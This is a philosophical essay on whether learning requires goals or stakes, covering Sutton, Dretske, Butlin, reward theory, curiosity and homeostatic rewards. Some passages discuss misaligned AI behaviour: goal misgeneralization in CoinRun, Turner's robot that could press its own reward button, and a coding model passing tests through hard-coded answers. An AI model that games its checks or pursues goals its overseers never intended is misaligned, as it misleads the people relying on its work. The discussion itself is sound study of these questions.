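Perhaps a learner needs only a goal, meaning an outcome that the whole system chooses its actions to achieve, and doesn't have to understand what its learning is for. A one-year-old who says "milk" wants milk but doesn't know why she is learning to talk. Similarly, a rat that learns to press a lever for food wants the food but knows nothing about the experiment. Game-playing programs seem to have a goal in this sense, but it is less clear that a language model does.

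### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, made goals central in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. Without a goal, he said, there is no better or worse, and large language models try to get by without one. His remarks suggest the following argument, although he did not state its first premise:

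1. Learning is change for the better.
2. A change is better or worse only by some standard.
3. Only a goal supplies such a standard.
4. Predicting text is not a goal, because it doesn't change the world.
5. So language models lack something that learning needs.

Sutton drew a narrower conclusion. He said that language models learn from training data and denied only that they learn from experience, meaning from trying things and seeing what happens. But his remark about better and worse would also apply to learning from data, so the wider argument needs an answer.

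Patel replied that the models do have a goal, to predict the next piece of text. Sutton answered that the text arrives whatever the model predicts, so the model is not trying to bring anything about. Patel granted that prediction was not a goal about the external world. On the definition of a goal used here, Sutton was right about pretraining.

Patel then asked about models trained to solve mathematics problems. One had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the answers right. Sutton conceded that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He treated mathematics as a special case because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas in the physical world one has to find out what actions lead to. But this exception is hard to confine to mathematics, because a model that writes a program, runs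 it and reads the error message also finds out what its action led to.

That leaves pretraining, where the argument depends on the premise that only a goal supplies a standard. Sutton's own account of learning gives a reason to doubt this. He said that people and animals learn how the world works by predicting what will happen and then seeing what does, and that reward plays only a small part. Suppose a traveller expects a flight to take three hours and it takes four. Her next estimate will be better, whether or not she ever wants to make the trip again. The standard here is accuracy, and it also applies to pretraining, because the text shows which piece came next. Sutton objected that the next piece of text is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. This explains why pretraining doesn't teach a model the consequences of its own actions, but the model's predictions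 can still become more accurate.

The word "goal" also changes meaning between the premises. A forum post, *Two notions of a goal*, distinguishes a *target state*, which an agent acts to bring about, from a *success metric*, which measures how well things are going. For an animal, eating an ice cream might be a target state, and the value its brain registers while eating would be the success metric. If "goal" means a success metric, pretraining has one, namely the accuracy of its predictions. If it means a target state, pretraining has none, but learning, understood as change for the better, doesn't require one. So neither meaning makes both the third and fourth premises true.

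### Dretske's bird

The philosopher Fred Dretske held instead that nothing is an agent until it has learned something. On his theory, which Butlin sets out and then amends, an agent's thoughts control its behaviour, and only learning can give internal states that kind of control.

Dretske's theory fits a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird pecks at various things as it explores, and the red pellets taste good. Whenever one is in view, the bird's visual system goes into a certain state. The good taste strengthens the connection between that state and pecking, and in time the bird picks out red pellets and eats them. It now meets three conditions:

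1. An internal state of the bird goes together with a feature of its surroundings, the presence of red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes together with red pellets.

The last condition matters most. The state came to control the pecking because it was a reliable sign of pellets, so Dretske says that the bird now uses the state as a sign, and even that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer wired it to do so. Evolution made the corresponding connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Neither the thermostat nor the plant is an agent, because neither learned its connection.

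Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning must make the connection when evolution or design could make the same one. Butlin grants Dretske the point, though he thinks a full defence of it would need more than the awkwardness of calling plants and thermostats agents.

If Dretske is right, learning can't require the learner to be an agent already, because then nothing could become one. A defender of Sutton might say that the bird already had a goal, because it hatched with a liking for certain tastes. But that liking only has to work as a success metric. Before the bird had tried a red pellet, eating red pellets could not have been one of its target states.

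### Butlin's amendment

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier, meets them all. After training, a pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training strengthened this causal link because the pattern was a good sign of pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything. It has a *function*, which is what a part or system is for, but no goal, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood but no goal.

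On Butlin's amended account, a system has goals only if its learning is sensitive to how its present outputs affect its later inputs and rewards. For example, suppose a learner gets two pulls in a room with two levers. The left lever pays 1 coin and changes nothing. The right lever pays nothing but opens the door to a second room, where the only lever pays 10 coins. If the learner compares only immediate payments, it will pull the left lever twice and end up with 2 coins. A Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.9 comes to value a first pull of the left lever at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and of the right lever at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It pulls the right lever first because doing so lets it reach the lever that pays 10 coins.

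Butlin applies the account to several machines:

| System | Feedback in training | Do its outputs affect its later inputs in training? | Does it have a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | The correct label | No | No |
| DQN, the Atari player | Changes in the game score | Yes | Yes |
| Learner on a bandit problem | A payment | No | Generally not |
| Supervised copy of an agent | The agent's own choice of action | No | No |
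| Pretrained language model | The next word | No | No |

In a *bandit problem*, the learner faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one. It receives reward and improves, but its choices never change the situation it faces next. Receiving reward is therefore not enough for having a goal. This also weakens another of Patel's suggestions, that pretraining is reinforcement learning over a very short horizon because the model makes a guess and then sees the correct answer. Even if that description were right, a one-step horizon would leave the model with something like a bandit problem.

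The supervised copy is the hardest case. Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation it meets and train a second network to match its moves. The two networks might play identically, but Butlin says that only DQN has a goal. DQN makes its moves because similar moves led to points, whereas the copy makes them because they matched the recording. The points explain the copy's moves only indirectly, because its training data came from DQN.

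An observer could predict the two networks equally well by assuming that both were trying to score, so it seems odd that only one of them has a goal. Butlin looks at history because neither DQN nor AlexNet does much reasoning before it produces an output, so their present workings alone would not easily explain why one is an agent and the other isn't. This is a good reason to consider a system's history, but it doesn't show that two systems with the same abilities, even in new situations, could differ in whether they have goals.

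Butlin says that AlexNet's training "may reasonably be described as a process of learning", because the system changes systematically in response to feedback, its performance improves, and its designers built it to change in this way. If he is right, AlexNet has learned without having a goal, so a goal isn't necessary for learning. Sutton could deny that this is learning, but he would be assuming his conclusion if his only reason were that AlexNet has no goal. Learning also serves no goal when people pick up an accent without meaning to.

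Butlin uses "goal" in a thin sense. He does not mean that DQN has a goal in mind, as a person might, or that its behaviour is goal-directed in the sense that psychologists contrast with habit. Requiring a goal in either of those fuller senses would exclude DQN as well as AlexNet. It would also be harder to defend, since it would exclude habits that rats acquire through long practice.

### Language models after reinforcement learning

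When a pretrained model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so planning ahead would be useful. Butlin argues that predicting other people's text didn't teach the model to choose words for what they make possible later. To learn that, it would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences of outputs.

Reinforcement learning supplies both. Suppose that a model is given a word problem, writes out its working and gets a reward if the final answer is right. The line "let x be the number of apples" gets no reward by itself, but it makes the later lines easier to get right. Training makes such lines more likely because of what tends to follow them. Even the simplest methods, which give every piece of text equal credit, can do this. Butlin says that Monte Carlo control, which just averages the total reward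 that followed each action, is enough for agency, even when the system doesn't represent where its actions lead.

The verdict also depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, the early words change the later inputs, and the model passes Butlin's test. If the whole answer is one output, the model answers, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated problem, so its training looks like a bandit problem. Butlin treats the whole sentence as the output when he discusses translation systems that compare several complete sentences before choosing one, and he concludes that such a system is not an agent. By the same reasoning, a chatbot whose training consisted only of single scored answers would be a borderline case.

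By Butlin's standard, a model that learns by running code and reading the error messages clearly has goals, however one counts its outputs, because the computer's response depends on what the model did and arrives before its next output. Pretraining may even have helped, because a model that can predict how a program or a user will respond already has part of what it needs to choose actions for their effects.

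During pretraining, a language model becomes able to write grammatical English, translate French and do arithmetic. If learning required a goal, the model would have begun to learn only later, when its reinforcement learning began. It makes more sense to say that it learned these things first and acquired goals afterwards.

### Reward and goals

So far, this report has treated giving a system a reward as giving it a goal. Reinforcement-learning researchers call a strong version of this idea the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives over time.

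In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) accept that the hypothesis has been fruitful but think researchers should treat it with more caution. They cite Bowling and colleagues' proof that a standard reward function can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four come from expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences behave over time. One of the four, *completeness*, requires the person to either prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. The preferences of someone who thinks that justice and happiness cannot be measured against each other don't meet this condition.

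Another condition, *independence*, conflicts with preferences that many people report in a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Offered £1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, they take the certain million. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Let u(5), u(1) and u(0) be the values of the three outcomes. The first choice requires

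0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

and the second requires exactly the opposite, so no set of values fits both. A person who dislikes giving up a certainty has an intelligible aim, but a reward function of the standard kind can't express it. There may therefore be goals that no such reward captures. This doesn't prevent simple machines from having simple goals, but it does count against treating "goal" and "reward" as two names for the same thing.

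The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a designer could express as a reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, asked what a trained system would aim at. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that it could change its own future behaviour by pressing the button. Turner argues that it would have no motive to do so, because training has strengthened tendencies related to rubbish and none related to the button. By his test, a system aims at reward if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

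Training selects systems for getting reward, but that does not mean the systems it produces must want reward. Turner points out that natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet most people do not make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in a maze, training favours agents that seek red things as strongly as it favours agents that seek reward.

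Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world, so it doesn't cover R-Max, one of Butlin's examples. R-Max learns what each action leads to, calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions a fixed number of steps ahead, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Such a system aims at reward in an obvious sense. According to a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods do too. Turner acknowledged that language models are a further complication. They have read about reward before their own reinforcement learning starts, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

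*Two notions of a goal* offers a compromise, arguing that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as a target state but that reward remains the measure of their success. An agent that keeps learning has to decide when to use what already works and when to look for something better, and it needs a common measure to compare the two. This seems right for such agents. Once a policy has stopped learning, researchers have to change its circumstances to find out what it pursues.

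### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

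The Atari agents that failed when researchers changed their games had mostly lost their skill, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skill and used it to get somewhere else. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. The probability of that path is p_agt(τ) if the policy pursues some reward, and p_dev(τ) if the policy was not optimised for anything. On their definition, an agent that scores badly has the wrong goal if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. This test depends only on behaviour, so a copy of the agent trained by supervised learning would have the same goal as the original, contrary to Butlin's view.

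Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for a much simpler grid game. In CoinRun they had to guess what the agent was pursuing. They considered whether it was heading for a tall wall rather than moving right, and further tests favoured moving right. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it. But this difference may be small. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin on 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

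Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows how a means can turn into an end. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

Varying the training corrected much of this. The CoinRun error became far less common when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in it.

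Whether an agent learns the intended goal also depends on what its training optimises. Suppose a coin worth 1 point lies at the right-hand end of 99 per cent of levels and elsewhere in the rest, and an agent always runs right. Its average score is 0.99, so training that maximises the average can add only 0.01. But on a level where it misses the coin, its *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible one, is a full point. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a proof that the wrong goal can survive training that approximately maximises the average score, but not training that approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid games, existing regret-based methods resisted the error better than standard training did, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

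The agent had to find its way through levels it had never seen, so it was not repeating a fixed series of moves, although one could still call "run right" a habit and not a goal. More recent work also suggests that the goals such agents acquire have some structure. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Many of the agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

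Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two objects it had never had to choose between. Even so, the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the rest. The agents' history also mattered, as they often still preferred the first object's features after the second stage, even when those features no longer had anything to do with reward. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to find a yellow line, had chosen a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore find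 regularities in what an agent comes to pursue, but they can't infer its goal from the reward alone.

### The objection that the goal belongs to the designer

A thermostat that keeps a house at 20 degrees serves the householder's goal and has none of its own. Perhaps the same is true of every machine, including one that learns from reward, because people choose the reward and the reward determines what the machine pursues.

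The kitchen robot discussed in *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) is poor evidence that a robot's goal is really its designer's. Sutton and three colleagues had suggested that such a robot would have to develop perception, memory, language and even social skills just to maximise cleanliness. Glukhov replied that it might instead get rid of the dishes, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a person has to build in constraints beforehand and check them again whenever the family gets a new pet, such as a parakeet. Glukhov is right that the standard of good behaviour has to come from outside the robot, but a robot that destroyed the crockery would be pursuing something its designer never wanted.

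A goal can also belong to someone who did not choose it. Sutton said in his interview that a squirrel's reward may have to do with getting nuts, and that animals in general seek pleasure and avoid pain. The squirrel did not choose to like nuts. A defender of the objection can reply that the squirrel's goal can't belong to anyone else, because evolution has no goals. But most people's goals owe something to the wishes of other people, who do have goals. For example, a girl who starts the piano only because her parents insist may later want to play well herself.

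Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that learning transfers control from the designer to the machine. In his example game, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right, and a simple program has to move the same way to block the attacker. The program doesn't connect the arrows with directions at first, but successful blocks gradually change the probabilities of its moves until it responds correctly. Although the designers wrote the learning rule, the program's own history determines how it responds to a left arrow. Räz concludes that agents have to acquire control by learning, much as people do after birth.

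This is a good answer to anyone who says that the designers make the program's moves for it. It is less effective against the objection that the program's goal is borrowed, because the designers still decided that blocking the attacker would count as success, even though the program has its own way of doing it.

CoinRun is a better counterexample. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which they placed at the end of every training level to see whether this would mislead the agent. An engineer could easily do the same by accident. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still headed for the end of the level. To predict where it will go, we need to know what it came to pursue, and we can't learn that from a description of the reward. In that sense the goal is the agent's own. One objection is that the agent loses nothing if it never reaches the end of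 the level, but that would be equally true if it had somehow chosen the goal for itself.

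## Whether learning requires that something matters to the learner

An outcome *matters* to a learner, as the term is used here, if the learner cares about it or is better or worse off because of it. A Go player who has lost a tournament may lie awake going over her losing move. KataGo changes its weights after it loses practice games, but it would be odd to say that it minds losing. By Butlin's functional standard it has a goal, since training shaped its moves by what they led to. It could have that goal without caring whether it wins.

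Some philosophers think that nothing can learn, or at least understand what it learns, unless something matters to it. They disagree about what makes things matter to a learner. John Haugeland traced it to a sense of oneself, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus to emotion and a vulnerable body, and Hans Jonas to being alive.

### Computers that don't give a damn

The philosopher Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn, and he thought that nothing could have a mind unless it cared. *Giving a Damn* (MIT Press, 2016), a collection of essays on his work, takes its title from his complaint.

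His best-known examples come from the essay "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), which Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, goes through in detail. A friend of Haugeland's had a tame white rat that followed her round the campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that she could hardly move without crushing it. She sheepishly took down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded. German has different words for being sheepish in the sense of simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing. His argument was roughly this:

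1. Understanding ordinary language requires understanding such things as embarrassment, guilt and shame.
2. Only a being with a sense of itself, which events can enhance or damage, can understand these.
3. Computers have no such sense of themselves.
4. So computers do not understand ordinary language.

To reach a conclusion about learning, one has to add that nobody learns a language in the full sense without coming to understand it.

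Current language models can choose a suitable German word and explain why the story is funny. If translation is a good test of understanding, the second or third premise is false. A defender of the argument will probably give up the test instead, because the people who wrote the model's training text had felt embarrassment. Their choice of words carries information about it, which a model could use without having felt anything. This is plausible, but the defender then needs to find something else that a model can't do because it lacks a self.

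The second premise is also somewhat too strong. A woman who has never been jealous can understand *Othello*, presumably because she has wanted things and been afraid of losing them. So a reader may need some related feelings, but she doesn't need to have felt the one the story is about. Even then, the argument covers only language about people's lives, and gives no reason to think that a machine must have feelings to learn long division.

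In *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland developed a broader version that does cover subjects like arithmetic. Suppose a surveyor measures a field twice and gets two different areas. She won't accept both results. She checks her instruments and measures again because she is committed to getting the area right. Haugeland held that thinking about an object at all depends on this kind of commitment. Understanding requires a person to hold her judgements to a standard by rejecting results that can't be right, and she will do that only if it matters to her whether she is right.

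But a coding model that reruns its program until the tests pass also refuses to tolerate a bad result. Dismissing its persistence because it doesn't care would be circular. A better reply looks at which results the model accepts. A program can pass a test because someone has hard-coded the expected answer, and a model that accepts such a program isn't committed to writing one that works. It may be committed to nothing, or only to passing the test, like a student who cheats in an exam. Haugeland's idea can then be partly tested by behaviour, though some models will do better than others.

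### Emotion and expertise

Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's argument starts from their account of how people become experts, which Stuart summarised in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004). A novice driver follows rules that require no feel for driving, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine and changes up when it seems to be racing. At the third stage, competence, the driver notices far more than she can attend to, and she has no rule for what to ignore. When she leaves a motorway on a curve, she has to decide for herself that her speed matters and the gear doesn't. Because the choice was hers, she feels relieved if she gets round safely and shaken if she starts to skid.

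At proficiency, the stage after competence, a driver sees at once that she is going too fast but still has to work out what to do. An expert's foot simply comes off the accelerator. Stuart Dreyfus thinks people get beyond competence by learning from examples without rules, and that this seems to require deeply felt satisfaction and remorse. He quotes Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at winning but don't give a damn about it. If Dreyfus is right about what learning from examples requires, and machines feel nothing, they should never get beyond competence.

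His evidence comes from nursing. Patricia Benner found that student nurses who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out. In *From beginner to expert* (1992), Benner, Tanner and Chesla drew on group interviews with 105 intensive-care nurses at eight hospitals, and observed some of them at work. Such interviews can show how nurses at different levels experience their work, but not whether detachment holds them back, since nurses who were already struggling may have become detached as a result.

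Machines have progressed beyond competence. Hubert Dreyfus reported in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that a backgammon program had reached the level of a good human tournament player after hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It learned from examples, and nobody had told it any principles of the game or which moves were correct. It presumably felt no remorse over its mistakes.

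Stuart Dreyfus's explanation of emotion's role makes this less surprising. He says that good and bad emotional experiences strengthen the ways of seeing a situation that worked and inhibit those that didn't. A reward signal does much the same. He adds that enjoying victory is not enough, because learners must also take responsibility for their choices and replay them in their minds. But DQN, the Atari player, stored its past moves and trained on them repeatedly, so machines don't lack replay. The remaining difference would be responsibility, but Dreyfus doesn't explain why feeling responsible should improve learners' play, except by making them review it more carefully.

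### Where the reward comes from

Hubert Dreyfus was the most famous philosophical critic of AI, but he liked reinforcement learning. He thought that in supervised learning, the person who chooses the examples supplies the intelligence. A reinforcement learner needs only feedback from the world, and if the world changes, the feedback changes and the learner adapts. He thought this fitted how people acquire most of their skills.

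Hubert Dreyfus objected that a programmer still has to decide what earns reward. This is easy if the machine is looking for the shortest route across a city, because each street has a length, or if it is playing a game with a winner. It is much harder if the machine has to visit a sick friend. The programmer would need a rule for how satisfying every possible action, such as staying longer or mentioning the illness, would be in every possible situation. Dreyfus argued that people neither have nor need such a rule, because they sense directly, through their needs, desires and emotions, whether they are behaving appropriately. If these depend on having a vulnerable body and growing up in a culture, reinforcement learners have a very long way to go.

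Developers have since trained reward models on people's choices between answers instead of writing the rule themselves. This partly supports Hubert Dreyfus's view, because the sense of what is appropriate still comes from people who have needs and emotions. But it also shows that a machine can acquire a good deal of that sense without a body. His forecast that substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future has not held up well.

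The contrast between a rule and a direct sense is also less sharp than he made it. A hungry person doesn't consult a rule to find out how good her soup is, but some process in her brain determines this, and a scientist might be able to describe it with a formula. A reinforcement learner doesn't consult its reward rule either. It only receives a signal, and the rule describes how that signal arises.

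### The argument from life

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas contrasted things like stones, which can go on existing without doing anything, with organisms, which constantly replace the matter they are made of and die if they stop. An organism always has something to lose because its existence depends on what it does, and Jonas thought this was where concern begins. Evan Thompson made a similar argument in *Mind in Life* (2007) about bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar is a molecule that becomes food only in relation to a bacterium that must feed to stay alive.

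Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-maintenance alone can't explain how things go better or worse for an organism long before it dies, because a system either maintains itself or falls apart. He therefore added the requirement of *adaptivity*, which means that an organism must be able to detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them. This rules out a candle flame, which keeps itself burning by drawing in air but does not act to counter a draught.

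In *Hegel against the machines*, a 2023 New Statesman essay, Jensen Suther finds an earlier version of the argument in Hegel. An organism's purpose is internal, because its parts exist to keep the whole going and no designer gave it that purpose. Iron reacts to moisture by rusting but doesn't intend to rust. A lion sees a gazelle as prey and a tree as somewhere to rest, because through pleasure and pain it experiences things as good or bad for the kind of animal it is. Suther praises Hubert Dreyfus for counting need as a mark of intelligence, but thinks he missed where needs come from. If only organisms have purposes of their own, nobody can build an artificial intelligence without building artificial life.

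The argument can be put like this:

1. Things matter to a being only if it has purposes of its own.
2. A being has purposes of its own only if it must keep itself in existence by its own activity, or belongs to a form of life that does.
3. Today's learning machines do not keep themselves in existence in this way.
4. So nothing matters to them.

The third premise is hard to deny. A language model's weights stay on a disk whether it answers well or badly. Jonas gave a reason to distinguish a hungry animal from a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. An animal's food becomes part of its body, whereas the charge never becomes part of the vacuum cleaner, which could sit in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and suffer little damage. Suther also says that the objectives of AI always derive from its programmers' ends. That claim is less secure, because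 the CoinRun agent learned to pursue the end of the level although its designers had rewarded only the coin.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. A hunger striker has a purpose that may kill her. Suther can reply that human beings maintain themselves in the light of social norms, which they can question and revise, so their purposes aren't limited to survival. But suppose medicine made someone indestructible, and she no longer needed food or shelter. Her friends' troubles would surely still matter to her. A defender can say that she acquired her concerns while she was mortal. If so, she needed vulnerability to acquire concerns but doesn't need it to keep them, and the defender has to show that there is no other way to acquire them, which a description of how animals acquire theirs doesn't do.

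The premise also covers very simple organisms. If a bacterium has purposes, sugar can matter to it in the sense that it will be worse off without any, but nobody thinks the bacterium cares. Being alive gives an organism a stake in what happens to it, but Haugeland wanted learners that care, and caring takes much more than metabolism.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

If learning always required a stake in the result, an animal would learn nothing from an experience that brings it no benefit. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested a similar prediction in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). They put hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day for 17 days and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on.

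On the eleventh day, before they reached the food, the rats in the third group still made about seven errors a run, compared with about three for the rats that had always found food. The next day, after a single feeding in the maze, the third group did about as well as the always-fed group or slightly better. The group that never found food improved only a little over the whole experiment.

One meal could not have taught the rats the way past 14 junctions. They must have learned the layout during the first ten days, when they had no strong reason to use what they knew. Tolman called this *latent learning*. The simple Q-learner from the two-step corridor could not have done the same. In the corridor, credit moved back one step on each pass, so if the Q-learner had first found food on its eleventh run through this maze, only its last choice would have changed by the twelfth. A machine that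 also learned a map of the maze could have worked out the other choices once it knew where the food was.

Tolman and Honzik's experiment shows that rats can learn without an external reward, but perhaps not without motivation. The unfed rats made somewhat fewer errors as the days went by, possibly because reaching the end got them out of the maze. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Tolman's theory treated latent learning as unmotivated, because it did not depend on reward or on the animal's motivational state. But he also describes findings that hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and will even cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Exploring the maze may therefore have mattered to the unfed rats too.

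Barto describes another experiment that separates learning from the use of what is learned. Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run for food, then tested them without depriving them of food first. They ran more slowly right away, without having to learn that food was less rewarding on a full stomach. So how much something matters to an animal at a given moment can affect how it uses its knowledge, even when the knowledge stays the same.

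These results make it hard to claim that each thing an animal learns must benefit it. They don't weaken the argument from life, because the rats were alive and hungry throughout. Jonas could say that an animal with needs explores because what it finds may matter later.

### Curiosity as a reward

*Intrinsic motivation* is the drive in people and animals to do something for its own sake. In a 1950 experiment by Harry Harlow and colleagues, monkeys worked for hours at a mechanical puzzle and learned to unlatch it without error, though they got no food for doing so. Barto, who founded modern reinforcement learning with Sutton, argues that machines can have a counterpart to this drive.

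Barto argues that the learner in reinforcement learning theory corresponds to one part of an animal, not the whole animal. This is a reply to the objection that nothing can matter to a machine whose reward comes from outside the learner. A biscuit is outside the dog, but the dog's brain produces the signal that makes the biscuit rewarding. A robot can also calculate its reward inside its body, based on what it remembers or expects, so it could be rewarded for finding something unexpected.

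In the simplest version, the reward is the error in the robot's own prediction. If the robot predicts that a room will have brightness p and observes brightness o, its curiosity reward is

r = (o − p)²

Suppose a robot can look into either of two rooms. In one, a lamp always has brightness 1. The robot first predicts 0.2, and after each look it moves its prediction halfway to what it saw. In the other room, a screen is black (0) or white (1) at random. The robot's best prediction there is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5.

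| Look | Prediction for the lamp | Reward for the lamp | Reward for the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The lamp is more rewarding on the first look. After that the screen is more rewarding, and the robot will watch it forever because it never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the improvement in prediction instead of the error. Between the first two looks at the lamp, the squared error falls by 0.48, and between the next two by 0.12. For the screen it doesn't fall. The robot now ignores the screen and studies the lamp until it has nothing left to learn about it.

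Rats show a similar pattern. Dember, Earl and Paradise (1957) let rats run round a figure-of-eight track. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which looked much the same throughout a rat's run, while the other had vertical stripes, which kept changing as the rat ran past. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but few switched in the other direction. The experimenters concluded that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to.

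The curious robot can explore without anybody rewarding each discovery, which counters the complaint that machines learn only what someone rewards them for learning. Its designer chose to reward prediction error, but evolution likewise made rats curious. Barto doubts that curiosity and hunger are sharply distinct, since both contribute to evolutionary success, though hunger does so more directly.

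He is careful not to claim too much from this. The learning procedure works the same way whatever produces its reward, and feelings of pleasure or displeasure are not part of the theory. So a designer who turns a game-playing program into a curious robot has changed only one formula. If the program didn't care about its score, it is hard to see why the robot would care about the lamp.

### Rewards that depend on need

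A meal is worth more to a starving animal than to one that has just eaten. The psychologist Clark Hull tried to explain this in the 1940s by saying that a reward is whatever reduces a bodily need. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) combined his idea with reinforcement learning. Their model animal has internal variables, such as its temperature and energy, and each has a *set point*, the level at which the body works best. The further the variables are from their set points, the larger the animal's drive D. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

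r = D(before) − D(after)

With one variable, the drive D can be the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3. For an animal at level 4, the meal lowers the drive from 36 to 9, a reward of 27. At level 7, the same meal lowers the drive from 9 to 0, a reward of only 9. At level 9, the meal takes the animal past the set point to 12. The drive rises from 1 to 4, so the reward is −3 and the animal does better not to eat.

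Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this reward, with later rewards counting for less, also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time. The animal can therefore learn to act before a need arises. For example, alcohol lowers a rat's temperature, and their simulated rat learned to warm itself when a cue signalled that an alcohol injection was coming.

This partly answers Hubert Dreyfus's objection. The designer doesn't have to specify how satisfying each action is, because that follows from the state of the body. The model also does roughly what Di Paolo asked for, since it detects that it is drifting away from a good condition and acts to return. But in a simulation, an energy level of 4 is bad only because someone has set the target at 10. If the level falls to 0, the simulated animal dies only if the programmer has added a line to end the run. A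 robot whose circuits failed when they overheated would have more at stake, although it would still not be rebuilding itself in Jonas's sense.

Even in animals, bodily needs can't explain all motivation. Barto notes that a hungry rat that explores instead of eating isn't reducing its hunger, and that animals don't try to return to boredom.

### The reward theory of desire

Some philosophers would say that these machines already want things. Juanda Tan defends this view in *Can machines have desires?*, using a theory from Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Schroeder held that desiring an outcome consists in treating it as a reward, not in the tendencies people usually associate with desire, which are to act and to feel pleasure on getting what one wants. In his theory, a system treats an outcome as a reward when representing that the outcome has happened produces a learning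 signal, which changes the system in ways that make it better at getting that outcome again.

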